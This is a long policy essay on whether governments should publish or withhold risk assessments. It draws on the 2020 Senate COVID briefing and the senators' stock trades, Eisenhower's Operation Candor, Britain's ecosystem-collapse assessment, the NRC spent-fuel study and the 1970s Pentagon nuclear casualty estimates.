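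On 23 January 2020 the Senate Health Committee (2020) announced that it and the Foreign Relations Committee would brief all senators the next day on a new virus in Wuhan, China. It was lawmakers' first briefing on the outbreak, according to The Washington Times (2020), and health officials confirmed the second American case during it. *Congress and Coronavirus* (2020) quotes a Politico report that only about 14 senators came. The organisers had arranged the briefing at the last minute, for the day when senators had to submit their questions for President Trump's impeachment trial.

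It is unclear whether the briefing was classified. It was closed to the public, and both the Politico reporters and The Hill's *Four senators sold stocks before coronavirus threat crashed market* called it classified. But neither the announcement nor the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's subsequent *HELP and SFRC Leadership Statement on Novel Coronavirus Outbreak Briefing* used the word. Senate offices could say publicly that a briefing was classified, as the Senate Finance Committee did about a different briefing eleven days later, in the headline *Grassley Receives Classified Briefing on Coronavirus* (2020).

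In March, news organisations reported that Senators Richard Burr, Kelly Loeffler, James Inhofe and Dianne Feinstein, or their families, had sold shares after the briefing and before the market crashed. Inhofe and Feinstein said they had not attended. Loeffler's first sale, worth between $50,001 and $100,000, was on the day of the briefing, and her trades continued until mid-February, according to Talking Points Memo's *Sen. Kelly Loeffler Defends Shady Stock Dump After Private Senate Meeting*. She said outside advisers had made the trades without her knowledge.

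Burr's sales raised the hardest questions. As chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, he could see almost all the secret reporting on the virus. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that warnings from the intelligence agencies had increased sharply by early February. On 31 January he sold about $110,000 of shares, less than four hours before the White House announced restrictions on travellers from China. On 7 February he co-wrote an article saying that the United States was better prepared than ever for threats like the coronavirus. On 13 February, the day after the Dow Jones index closed at a record high, he and his wife sold most of the shares in their retirement accounts. On 27 February he told a private gathering in Washington that the virus was probably comparable to the 1918 pandemic.

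Burr said he had relied only on public news, particularly CNBC's reporting from Asia. According to ProPublica, a person who apparently helped carry out the February sale told the FBI that Burr had mentioned the virus and its effect on supply chains, among other worries, but did not recall him mentioning CNBC. The FBI estimated that Burr had avoided more than $87,000 in losses.

Federal agents seized his phone in May 2020, and he stepped aside as chairman. The agents had to let him claim Speech or Debate protection for the phone's contents before they could read them. The Speech or Debate Clause would protect a senator who warned the public, but it may also make it harder to prove that a senator traded on a briefing.

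The Justice Department brought no criminal charges. It closed its inquiries into Loeffler, Inhofe and Feinstein in May 2020 and dropped its investigation of Burr in January 2021, as the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department ordered to release more details of warrant* (2022) recounts. The Senate ethics committee dismissed a complaint against Loeffler in June 2020, and the Securities and Exchange Commission ended its inquiry into Burr in January 2023 without taking action. Prosecutors would have had to prove that a senator knowingly traded on important nonpublic information, which is difficult when the virus is in the news every day.

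So the episode shows why people suspect that legislators might profit from confidential briefings, though it does not establish that anyone profited from the one on 24 January. Burr's different messages to the public and to a private audience would look bad even if every trade was lawful. But keeping the assessments inside the executive would not have removed the temptation, because executive officials own shares too. Congress could deal with it more directly by banning anyone in either branch who receives such briefings from trading individual shares.

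The complaint that the public was not warned is harder to answer. On 4 February, after his staff's classified briefing, Senator Chuck Grassley publicly said that the virus did not appear to be an imminent threat to Americans who had not recently been to Hubei, the province around Wuhan. He may have been repeating in good faith what the officials believed, but voters could not see the evidence behind his reassurance.

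Confidential briefings also competed with public hearings for officials' time. On 12 February a Senate committee held an open hearing on whether the country was ready for a pandemic. According to ThinkAdvisor's *7 Things the Senate Is Hearing About Covid19, for Agents* (2020), the committee's chairman said the witnesses he wanted from the Department of Homeland Security and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could not come because they were already booked for a closed briefing of the full Senate. The officials could have briefed senators in the morning and answered questions in public that afternoon, leaving out whatever had to stay secret.

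## The case for telling the public

If the laboratory in the example has an accident, most of the people who die will never have seen the assessment. Some of them would have kept a month's medicine at home if they had known about the risk. Others would have done nothing differently but would still have wanted to know, as a patient wants to hear the risks of an operation she has already decided to have.

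The comparison with surgery fits best when the people who know about a risk are also the ones imposing it. A surgeon needs consent because she is about to put the patient at risk, and the physicists at Trinity were in a similar position. A government that learns of an asteroid or a dying forest may not have created the danger. Its silence is a failure to warn, which is easier to excuse if the warning would do harm.

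Central government also does only part of the preparation for a disaster. Farmers decide what to plant, shops decide how much stock to hold, and local councils look after people who lose their homes. In *Are we being told enough about the ecological collapse?*, Champion (2026), an English councillor, complains that Whitehall handles the subject behind closed doors as a security matter and leaves communities unprepared. And voters can punish a government for ignoring a warning only if they know it received one.

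### Who has to justify a secret

The philosopher Sissela Bok, in her book *Secrets* (1982), accepts some secrecy because people need some control over what others know about them. Nobody has to justify keeping a diary private. But she thinks the burden of proof shifts when the person keeping the secret has power over others, because secrecy then shields that power from the people who might check it. A government therefore has to justify withholding information from its citizens. Officials could easily justify withholding a technician's name, but they would find it harder to justify withholding information that gave only the likelihood of an accident.

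Bok's rule does not settle who decides whether the officials have met the burden. If they decide in secret, they are judging their own case. The political theorist Dennis Thompson takes up this problem in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Some policies that voters might want work only if the details stay hidden, yet voters cannot hold anyone to account for a policy they can't see. Thompson argues that a government may keep a secret only if citizens and their representatives can debate the decision to keep it. For example, drivers don't know which cars are unmarked police cars, but they know that the police use them and can campaign to stop it.

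On this view, the US government could announce that it withholds anything that would identify a living source, and people could argue about that rule without hearing of the laboratory. The Manhattan Project would fail Thompson's test, because almost no one in Congress knew there was anything to debate. A rule letting officials withhold an assessment because it is too gloomy could be debated, but few politicians would want to defend it.

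Kant's older and weaker test requires only that the principle behind an action could survive being made public. The test is hypothetical, so it leaves room for secrecy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The entry also quotes the philosopher David Luban, who thinks officials are more likely to adopt policies that could withstand publicity if they expect the public to see them.

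Thompson's condition is weak because people may approve a rule without knowing how officials apply it. A defender of secrecy could also question whether citizens need to know the contents of an assessment. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* revisits Thompson's argument using the idea that political authority is content-independent, meaning roughly that people have reason to obey a legitimate decision whatever it contains. A secret decision might therefore bind citizens, but an assessment is a claim about the world, and people have no duty to believe a claim they have not seen.

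### Operation Candor

American officials had much the same argument in 1953. In November 1952, the United States had tested its first full-scale hydrogen device, which was about 500 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission planned to say only that its tests had "included experiments contributing to thermonuclear weapons research". Even that statement disturbed President-elect Eisenhower, according to Hewlett and Holl's official *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*.

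Secretary of State Dean Acheson had already asked five consultants, including Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles of the CIA, to rethink disarmament policy. A memo in the Truman Library (1952) shows that they wondered whether to write a report at all, because inquisitive journalists might get hold of it.

In January 1953, the State Department's Disarmament Panel recommended "a policy of candor toward the American people", and at least as much candour toward elected representatives and officials. The panel argued that the danger of nuclear weapons made people reluctant to think hard about them, while strict secrecy reduced the amount and quality of discussion. As a result, it thought, the government had fallen into a rigid policy of massive retaliation. The panel wanted the government to publish the number of weapons and how fast it was growing, but not how to build them. johnw's *An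 Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel* quotes the forecast that the public would have heard, of perhaps a thousand Soviet bombs within a few years and five thousand a few years after that.

The panel considered the objection that these facts would cause hysteria. It replied that the real danger was complacency.

Eisenhower liked the idea, but he also valued secrecy as a way to keep the Soviet Union off balance. His defence secretary, Charles Wilson, said candour would frighten people. In May a committee working for the National Security Council, the president's main forum on security policy, sided mostly with the panel. Its members thought the government could explain the arms race without making Americans lose heart or demand a preventive war, and without exposing intelligence sources or technical data. They wanted regular publication because they saw an informed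 public as "the best safeguard against extreme public reactions". They would not publish the number of American weapons, but suggested describing the area the weapons could devastate.

The speechwriter C. D. Jackson had to turn this into a presidential address, and every draft became a gruesome account of mass death. Eisenhower summed them up as "bang-bang, no hope, no way out at the end", johnw reports in *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor*. Eisenhower said he did not want to scare the country to death. He also argued, more persuasively, that people could not reach an intelligent understanding in an atmosphere of fear. Yet johnw asks whether the gloom was a fault in the drafts or simply reflected the situation. If both sides could soon destroy each other and neither had a good defence, a hopeful speech risked misleading people.

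In August the Soviet Union tested a device that used some thermonuclear fuel. Jackson proposed seven television programmes, but the idea leaked to the press, and officials began to contradict one another in public. One said the Soviet Union could hit American targets with the most destructive weapon ever devised, while Wilson said it was three or four years behind. In October Eisenhower ordered officials to clear every statement on thermonuclear weapons with Lewis Strauss, the Atomic Energy Commission's chair, who privately opposed Candor. Newspapers concluded that the project had been abandoned.

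Eisenhower eventually gave a speech at the United Nations on 8 December. He described the destructive power of the American stockpile in general terms and proposed that nuclear countries contribute material to an international agency for peaceful uses, a hopeful element missing from earlier drafts. Five days before the speech, he had ordered "a blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information, after a former congressional aide accused the physicist of being a Soviet agent.

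The government never followed the panel's advice, so nobody learned whether the numbers would have caused hysteria. There is better evidence that secrecy did harm. Hewlett and Holl blame it for the lasting but false belief that the Soviet Union had built a true hydrogen bomb within nine months of the American test. Even some of the atomic energy commissioners apparently did not know the simple facts. A later official panel concluded, in a Top Secret report that the US State Department has since published, that Americans' strength in the nuclear age had to be "nourished by effective knowledge".

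### The British ecosystem assessment

The British government planned to publish its assessment of ecosystem collapse in October 2025, at an event in the Natural History Museum that King Charles attended, but the launch did not happen. The Guardian's *National security threatened by climate crisis, UK intelligence chiefs due to warn* reported concerns that Downing Street had blocked it. According to reddmonitor's *How the UK government suppressed, then ignored, its own report*, government insiders told The Times that the assessment was "too negative" and might raise questions about the government's failure to act.

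Ministers in two departments then tried and failed to release the assessment at the COP30 climate summit in Brazil. According to *UK has ‘no future’ if it fails to act on ecosystem collapse*, insiders blamed Morgan McSweeney, an adviser to Keir Starmer, the prime minister at the time.

Ruth Chambers of Green Alliance, a think tank, requested the paper under freedom of information law, according to The Ecologist's *Biodiversity loss 'threat to security'*. The government published 14 pages on 20 January 2026. UK government analysts attached a confidence rating to each of their seven main judgements:

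| Judgement | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The decline of ecosystems threatens British security, and without major intervention it will continue to 2050 and beyond | Highly likely to continue (80–90%) | High |
| The knock-on effects include instability, conflict, migration and competition for resources | Likely (55–75%) | Moderate |
| Severe damage to the most important ecosystems would cause water shortages, poor harvests and new diseases | Highly likely (80–90%) | High |
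| Every critical ecosystem is on a path to irreversible collapse | No phrase attached | High |
| Some ecosystems start to collapse from 2030, and others from 2050 | Realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%) | Low |
| Countries exposed to collapse act to secure food and water | Likely (55–75%) | Moderate |
| Without a much more resilient food system, Britain could maintain its food security if collapse led countries to compete for food | Unlikely (25–35%) | Moderate |

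The analysts are most confident about the biology and least confident about the timing, and they say they are less confident about the security risks than about the human costs. Once collapse starts, coral reefs might take about ten years to change into a different kind of ecosystem, boreal forests 40 to 100 years, and the Himalayas anywhere from 50 to 1,000. The Amazon has lost 17% of its forest, and the analysts think it is likely to collapse once it has lost 20–25% if temperatures rise and fires continue.

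The Times also claimed to have seen a longer version. BusinessGreen's *Government accused of 'suppressing' report warning of catastrophic climate risks* reports that this version included the prospect of food system collapse and nuclear war. *Averting the path to disaster* (Perkins, 2026) cites an ITV News account in which water shortages in the Himalayas worsen tensions between China, India and Pakistan and could lead to nuclear exchanges. The published paper does not mention India, Pakistan or nuclear weapons. It says only that conflict and military escalation will become more likely within and between states.

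The publication date, the request and the text are on record. Ares, Morter and Bolton (2026), in *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security*, a House of Commons Library briefing, confirm that publication followed the request. The rest, including Downing Street's role and motive, depends on press reports that rely mostly on unnamed insiders. Monbiot (2026), in *30 x Never*, says the people who blocked the paper probably also shortened it, but he presents this as a guess.

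It is unclear who wrote the assessment. The environment department published it under its own name, but BBC's *Nature loss is a national security risk, intelligence group warns* attributes it to the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior officials who approve intelligence assessments for ministers. The Ecologist says the environment department led the work and sought the committee's expertise.

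The government may have had a good reason to shorten the text. British diplomats work with India, Pakistan and China, and an official prediction of nuclear war between them could make that harder. Under Bok's rule, though, the government would have to state and defend that reason. The delay is much harder to defend on security grounds, because the government released the 14 pages three months later and their reference list consists of published works.

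Publication helped people hold the government to account. In February 2026 The Guardian revealed that Britain would cut climate aid to poor countries and drop its protected budget for nature. Readers could compare those cuts with the government's own warning. A parliamentary committee questioned a minister, Mary Creagh, and heard from Richard Nugee, a retired general who called the assessment "seminal". The aid cuts seem to have gone ahead, so publication has so far embarrassed the government more than it has changed policy.

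Campaigners want the government to publish the rest. In September the Green Party leader, Zack Polanski, asked the prime minister to release the full text (Novara Media, *Zack Polanski Demands Full Release of Report Warning of Ecosystem Collapse*, 2026). Read (2026) argues in *Polanski Urges Government to Release Reports* that people cannot prepare for dangers they have not heard about. That is a good reason to publish the judgements on food, as the government has already done, but a weaker reason to publish a passage about war in the Himalayas, since a household could do little about it beyond storing food. Voters might still want that passage when they decide how much Britain should spend on foreign aid or defence.

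### Australia and Germany

Australia's Office of National Intelligence finished an assessment of the security risks of climate change in late 2022. The Albanese government had still not published it by late 2025, despite requests from a group of retired defence and security officials. The government published a separate civilian study of climate risks within Australia. Australians know the secret assessment exists and can argue about whether to release it, which satisfies at least part of Thompson's condition, but they have to argue without seeing it.

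Germany published its *National Interdisciplinary Climate Risk Assessment* in February 2025. Its foreign intelligence service, the BND, worked on it with the think tank adelphi, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and a research institute at a military university in Munich. The assessment covers risks to German security up to 2040.

Nobody seems to have identified any harm to national security from the German or British publications. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that Australia could safely publish its own assessment. The German publications were meant for the public from the start, so they could leave out anything sensitive, whereas the Australian assessment may include reports from secret sources or frank remarks about neighbouring governments. Some harm would also be hard to see from outside, such as a foreign official who stops sharing information.

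The reported leak to The Times is a harder test. If accounts of it are correct, the passages on China, India and Pakistan reached the press, and outsiders can trace no diplomatic crisis to them. But a foreign government can ignore a press account more easily than an official publication.

### Adversaries and careless readers

The remaining objections are that adversaries could use what a government publishes and that ordinary readers could misunderstand it. Oppenheimer answered the first in a 1953 article quoted by johnw. He thought the Soviet Union already had a rough idea of the size of the American stockpile, because anyone willing to analyse the published evidence could work it out. Private citizens do not do this, he wrote, but "we must expect that the enemy does". Secrecy about the total therefore kept Americans more ignorant than the Soviet Union.

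This answer works only for facts that an enemy can easily discover. Strauss told Jackson that he did not mind Eisenhower speaking to the nation but objected to any numerical comparison of the two stockpiles. A precise figure might have helped Soviet planners even if they already had a good estimate. The risk is greater for a list of weak points in a power grid, which would shorten an attacker's search.

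The objection is much weaker for natural hazards, which is why governments can publish general warnings about floods and pandemics, as Britain does in its National Risk Register. But people can still exploit the consequences of a natural disaster. The British analysts note that Britain depends on imported fertiliser and that China and Morocco dominate the world's phosphorus production. A hostile government might find this useful, though it could learn the same thing from trade statistics.

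Misreading is a more serious problem for the British paper. Carroll (2026), in *Ecosystem Collapse Threatens UK National Security, Spy Chiefs Warn*, wrote that severe food shortages could begin within five years. The analysts had given no date for food shortages, only a low-confidence date for the possible start of ecosystem collapse. In its article on Polanski's demand, Novara Media wrote that the paper "predicts" a national security crisis. The government insists that the paper describes a worst case and is not a prediction.

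A reader who doubts these accounts can check them against the published text in a few minutes, but cannot do the same for the nuclear passage. The original may have described a remote chance, with low confidence, or something close to an expectation, and readers of the press accounts cannot tell which.

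## The case for writing a secret and a public version

The British government could have avoided some of the trouble over its ecosystem assessment by planning two versions from the start, both based on the same analysis. Readers with security clearance would get the full text, and everyone else would get a version without the dangerous details.

In the laboratory example, the public version might give a chance of about one in twenty that a laboratory accident somewhere starts a pandemic within ten years. It would include the analysts' confidence in that figure and a note that some of their evidence is secret. The secret version would add the laboratory's name and the technician's reports. A hospital manager could use the public version to decide how many masks to store.

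Writing two versions fails if a conclusion itself reveals the secret. If only one laboratory in the world studies a certain virus, a public warning about that virus identifies the laboratory, and its managers may start looking for whoever talked.

### Making the public text

The Obama administration's order on classification already pushes officials to separate secret text from public text. They must mark which portions of a paper are classified. If only a small part is classified, they are supposed to put that part in a separate addendum where practicable. The public version is then roughly the paper without its addendum.

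Writing the public version is harder when secret details appear throughout the argument, because the analysts have to go through the paper passage by passage, deleting some details and making others vaguer. Often they can do better by finding public evidence for the same point. If inspectors have published a report on broken safety equipment at similar laboratories, the public version can cite that instead of a technician's secret account. The analysts should make these changes themselves, because a security officer may not know which details a conclusion depends on.

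The agency that owns the secrets then reviews the draft for anything the analysts missed, including individually harmless facts that together reveal a secret.

Someone also has to check that the public version preserves both the secret version's conclusions and the doubts about them. Suppose most agencies put the chance of a pandemic at one in twenty, but one agency distrusts the technician and puts it at one in two hundred. If the analysts cut the dissent because it mentions a source, every remaining sentence will be true, but readers will be far more confident than the government is. The 2002 public paper on Iraq's weapons left out many of the doubts in the secret estimate. The best person to check is probably someone with clearance who wrote neither version, such as a congressional committee staffer, who could then say publicly whether the short version is fair. No general American rule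 seems to require this check.

If the analysts and the agency disagree about a passage, the agency has the initial advantage because the analysts cannot lawfully publish what it has classified. They can challenge the classification, and an appeals panel of officials from several agencies can overrule the agency, although the agency's head may then appeal to the president. In practice, the two sides tend to negotiate, which can take months.

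### The dispute over spent nuclear fuel

After the September 11 attacks, Congress wanted to know whether terrorists could cause a disaster where American nuclear plants store their used fuel. Plants first keep this fuel in pools of water and can later move it into dry casks. In late 2003 legislators told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, to commission a study from the National Academies, a private body of scientists that advises the government. They wanted a classified report within six months and an unclassified summary for "unlimited public distribution", as the National Academies later recalled.

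The Nuclear Regulatory Commission funded the National Academies' *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* with a grant, according to the report's front matter. The report was an outside review of storage that the commission had itself approved, and the commission later helped decide how much of it the public could read.

The panel delivered its classified report in July 2004. On 12 November the Academies asked the commission to review a proposed public version, according to the listing for the NRC's *NAS Document* (2004). The commission would not clear it. In January 2005 the commissioners met members of the panel, and NRC staff then gave the panel more secret information about security measures so it could decide whether to revise the classified report.

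On 14 March, while the public version was still blocked, the NRC (2005) sent Congress its own account of the study in two versions. The unclassified version addressed the panel's findings and recommendations by number, and a secret attachment followed under a separate letter. The public could therefore read the commission's objections about three weeks before it could read the findings themselves.

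The commission told Congress that the study "reinforces the validity" of its own research, which indicated that fuel storage was safe and secure. It agreed with many of the panel's points but thought some attack scenarios were unreasonable. It also thought some recommendations lacked a sound technical basis, such as the finding that it would be prudent to move fuel from the pools to dry storage earlier. It said the draft public versions were "inappropriate for public release".

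The director of the Academies' study called the commission's comments "an incomplete and less-than-accurate characterisation" of the findings, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The published text supports him on at least one point. The panel had written that the commission might decide earlier movement was prudent at some plants, depending on further studies of each one. In its summary for Congress, the commission left out that condition and then criticised the finding as unsupported.

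The panel was also less reassuring than the commission's account suggested. It thought a successful attack on a pool would be difficult but possible, and that in some cases it could release a large amount of radioactive material.

In the commission's defence, it told Congress plainly that it disagreed with the panel, and it was already working with the industry on studies of individual plants. The commission and the panel also disagreed on technical grounds about which attacks were plausible, and no public version could have settled that dispute because the evidence was secret.

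The argument over the text ended quickly once Congress pressed. On 29 March the commission sent the Academies the results of another staff review it had ordered. That day Representative Edward Markey wrote to the commission asking it to resolve its objections without delay. The staffs met and agreed on 30 March, according to the NRC, and the Academies published the public report on 6 April. Nils Diaz, the commission's chairman, said in an NRC press release that the challenge had been to balance the public's right to know against the duty to protect information useful to terrorists.

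The panel's chair, Louis Lanzerotti, said the public report kept every finding and recommendation. The panel had removed only national security information and "safeguards information", which is protected but unclassified detail about nuclear security. In May the NRC told Markey that the published version contained the "vast majority" of the information in the version it had received for review. If that is right, the two sides argued for more than four months over a small part of the text.

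Some of those cuts may have been important, and outsiders can't check. But the commission was a poor choice to decide which passages were dangerous, since it could also delay the report and criticise it in public. An official with no stake in the findings could have made the security decisions just as well. Congress could also have set a deadline for the public version and told the commission to hold its public criticism until readers had both texts.

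The delay harmed more than public debate. The panel found that limits on sharing information were slowing efforts to fix the weaknesses it had studied. It recommended that the commission share more of its analyses with the companies that ran the plants and made the casks. The commission set up an internal task force to review what it withheld.

### Five years for the grid report

The Academies waited much longer to publish a study of terrorism and the electricity grid. The panel finished in 2007 and believed that its text contained no restricted information, but the Department of Homeland Security, which had paid for the study, classified the entire report. The Academies asked to see the guidance behind the decision but did not get it. They formally requested a new review in 2010, and the department reversed its decision in August 2012. The Academies published *Terrorism and the Electric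 Power Delivery System* that November, without a few pages that the department still considered secret.

Many of the recommendations were for companies, state regulators and equipment makers whose staff mostly had no clearance, so the people who could have strengthened the grid had to wait to read them. The department might reply that electricity companies needed time to act first, but this was therefore a poor reason to withhold the recommendations. In a new foreword, the heads of the Academies regretted the delay and argued that faster progress required openness.

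Because the department classified the whole grid report, it never had to say which passages were dangerous. If it had started by identifying the few pages it eventually withheld, it might have published the rest in 2007. Congress had ordered a public version of the fuel study, and legislators asked about that version when it was late. Congress apparently hadn't ordered one for the grid report.

### Britain's two registers

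Britain avoids some of these disputes by routinely producing a public version. The secret version is the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's ranking of the most serious dangers to the country. Officials call the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) the "external version" of that assessment. They wrote it mainly for emergency planners, including businesses and charities, and direct households to a separate website about preparing for emergencies.

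The 2025 register covers 89 risks in nine themes, from terrorism to natural hazards, according to BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), a summary from a professional body for people who keep organisations running in a crisis. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case and score its likelihood and impact from one to five.

The likelihood bands run from below 0.2% to above 25%, measured over two years for deliberate attacks and five years for everything else. The fourth band covers 5% to 25%, so a pandemic would get the same score whether its chance was one in twenty or one in five. The broad bands make the register easier to publish, because an adversary learns little from them, but they also make it hard for readers to tell whether a danger is growing.

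Impact scores combine deaths, economic costs and other kinds of harm. The top band for deaths starts just above 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people and a pandemic that killed hundreds of thousands would get the same mark for deaths, although the written scenarios would show the difference. This is a serious weakness for assessing catastrophic risk, because the register's rankings are least precise for the worst dangers.

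In the public version, officials leave out or merge a small number of scenarios that they consider too sensitive. They also leave out slow-moving problems such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, which they assess separately. Officials use reasonable worst cases in both the public and secret versions, so neither covers the most extreme events, such as human extinction.

The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes how officials produced the previous edition. They consulted experts inside and outside government to identify the risks. The department or other public body that "owned" each risk then scored its likelihood and impact. This means that people who know the subject do the scoring, but it also creates a milder form of the NRC's problem, because a department that has neglected a danger judges how bad it is.

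A House of Lords committee criticised the government's approach as too centralised and too secretive in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). It wanted officials to publish the contents of the secret assessment by default, withholding only what posed a direct risk to national security. It also wanted the government to look further ahead and to create an office for preparedness under a chief risk officer.

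The government moved part of the way when it based the 2023 register directly on the secret assessment that officials had completed the year before. It now reassesses risks more often instead of waiting for one large review, and the 2025 register is the first to draw on that process. But officials still choose what to publish, and readers without a clearance cannot compare the two versions. Under the committee's presumption, officials would need a reason for each omission. A parliamentary committee with access to both versions could check those reasons, and perhaps the scores.

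### An American law without a secret annex

The United States enacted the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 to try to set up a regular assessment of the largest dangers. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate the assessment with more than a dozen other departments and agencies.

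The Act requires a report within a year of its enactment and every ten years after that. The report must cover severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. It must include experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten. It must also include explanations that a lay reader can follow. The report goes to the armed services committees of both chambers of Congress, the Senate's homeland security committee and the House's transportation and infrastructure committee.

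As first written, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) called for an unclassified report that could include a classified annex (a secret part attached to a public text). The amended bill kept this option, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The assessment would be unclassified, with an optional classified version. A related strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe would be public, with an optional secret annex for the relevant committees and agencies.

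None of this is in the final law. The "annex" mentioned in the U.S. Code is the civilian strategy, which officials must attach to federal emergency plans. Congress also dropped the director of national intelligence from the list of officials taking part and cut a report on how the government would keep working after a catastrophe. Those changes removed some of the material most likely to need secrecy, but left the form of the assessment open. The department could give the committees a classified report and publish nothing, or publish everything, without breaking the Act.

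In practice the public got a long report. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, carried out the analysis at a research centre that RAND runs for the department. They summarised the likelihood of each danger and the quality of the evidence:

| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | An eruption of the largest class about once in 15,000 years | Clear that such eruptions happen, weaker on when, where and their global effects |
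| Asteroid or comet | Devastation of a city-sized area about every 100 years, global devastation about every 10 million | A geological record and observations of nearby objects |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to more than 80% | Good on direct effects, less certain on indirect ones |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades |
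| Pandemic | No single figure, but human behaviour is making one more likely | Strong that natural pandemics will increase, little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| Artificial intelligence | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The supervolcano figure works out to about a 0.2% chance over the 30 years Congress asked about. The researchers could not calculate a similar figure for nuclear war or AI, and they included a section on why they did not focus on probabilities. They concluded that overall catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising. They recommended more federally funded research, and detailed plans only for dangers with adequate evidence.

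This is a useful public document, but no classified companion seems to be on record. The lack of one matters most for dangers like the one in the laboratory example. Willis and colleagues found little evidence on pandemics that start with an accident, but intelligence agencies might have some. With a classified version, analysts could have used any such evidence and told the public whether it raised or lowered their estimate, without describing the evidence itself.

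Even the report's official status is unclear. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, calls it the department's first assessment under the Act and says it was published around the end of October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline. But the researchers say their results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion, and that the work will help inform FEMA's response to the Act.

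The Act also requires FEMA to lead an exercise to test the civilian strategy within a year of its completion, and the department to report the results to Congress. There seems to be no public record of the strategy or the exercise. The department may be badly organised for the task. The OECD's *Country case study* found that the department had no office responsible for assessing risk across all the bodies that work on homeland security. An official told the OECD that a pilot project with RAND had taken three or four years to produce ten papers on emerging risks.

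FEMA's future has also been in doubt. The Trump administration and some members of Congress have been reviewing its role, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*. The second assessment is due by December 2033. Unless Congress amends the Act before then, the department can again choose whether to write a secret version, a public one or both.

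## Whether more readers correct errors in an assessment

If the department publishes its second assessment, scientists outside government can look for mistakes in it. Analysts who work together often share assumptions and are unlikely to question them. In the laboratory example, they might all assume that staff would report an accident within a day. A virologist who has worked in a similar laboratory might know that frightened staff wait a week, which would make an outbreak much harder to contain.

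Sceptics think outside readers are as likely to add errors as to remove them. The virologist has not read the technician's reports. A vaccine company would like a high estimate, and a legislator who opposes the spending would like a low one. Analysts may change a sound figure just to end the argument.

Each side can point to a case from the 1970s in which outsiders reviewed secret work on nuclear war.

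### The Pentagon's 800,000 deaths

In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted the United States to prepare for a limited nuclear war, in which each side would attack the other's missile silos and bases but spare its cities. The idea made little sense if even a limited attack would kill millions of civilians. In March he told a Senate subcommittee that such an attack on the United States might cause "hundreds of thousands" of civilian casualties, compared with tens or hundreds of millions in an all-out war.

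Several senators doubted this, and Clifford Case of New Jersey asked to see the basis for it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on counterforce attacks* (1974) records that Schlesinger returned on 11 September with computer calculations. The Pentagon had imagined a Soviet attack with a one-megaton warhead on each of the 1,054 American silos. It estimated that about 800,000 civilians would die if extensive civil defence was available and people used it.

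*Limited Nuclear War*, a Scientific American article by the physicists Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel, describes what happened next. They were not neutral, since both had worked on reviews of the Pentagon's figures and opposed the policy. The senators were still sceptical, so they turned to the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office that served Congress. It convened a panel of scientists that included Drell and was led by Jerome Wiesner, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

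In February 1975 the panel reported that the casualty figures were "substantially too low". The Pentagon had paid too little attention to deaths in the weeks and years after the explosions. It had also assumed one warhead per silo, but a Soviet commander who wanted to destroy the silos would probably have used more. The panel questioned several other assumptions and asked the Pentagon how many silos each attack would destroy. A low casualty estimate would be of little use to the senators if the attack also left most of the missiles intact.

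The Pentagon recalculated and sent the committee new estimates in July. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), the record of a later hearing, reprints them. These are the estimates for attacks on the silos alone:

| Attack on each silo | Estimated deaths | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Original: one 1-megaton warhead | About 800,000 | Not given |
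| Two 0.55-megaton warheads, both exploding in the air | About 4 million | Not given |
| Two 0.55-megaton warheads, one in the air and one at the surface | 5.6 million | 42% |
| Two 3-megaton warheads, one in the air and one at the surface | 18.3 million | 80% |
| Two 3-megaton warheads, both at the surface | About 20 million | Not given |

The attack estimated to kill 5.6 million people used 1.1 megatons on each silo, hardly more than the original. Most of the sevenfold increase in estimated deaths must therefore have come from assumptions about how the warheads exploded, where the fallout went and who had shelter. The estimate rose further to 18.3 million because the warheads in that attack were more than five times as powerful, not because a mistake was corrected.

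Schlesinger had used the 800,000 figure to argue that nobody could dismiss limited attacks on the ground that they would kill huge numbers of civilians. The new estimates undermined that argument. They also made the attack look pointless, since more than 200 silo-based missiles would survive even if 80% of the silos were destroyed. In fairness to Schlesinger, he had stated the condition about civil defence, and even 20 million deaths would be far fewer than the worst estimates for an all-out war.

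### How one assumption changes the toll

Most of the deaths would come from fallout, because the silos are mainly in thinly populated places. A warhead that explodes at the surface melts or vaporises thousands of tons of soil, which mixes with radioactive material, rises about eight miles and comes down over the next day or so. A warhead that explodes about 1,000 feet up produces much less local fallout. The Pentagon found that both were about equally good at destroying silos, but that surface explosions could cause four times as many fallout deaths. An analyst's estimate of the deaths therefore depends heavily on a guess about which the attacker would choose.

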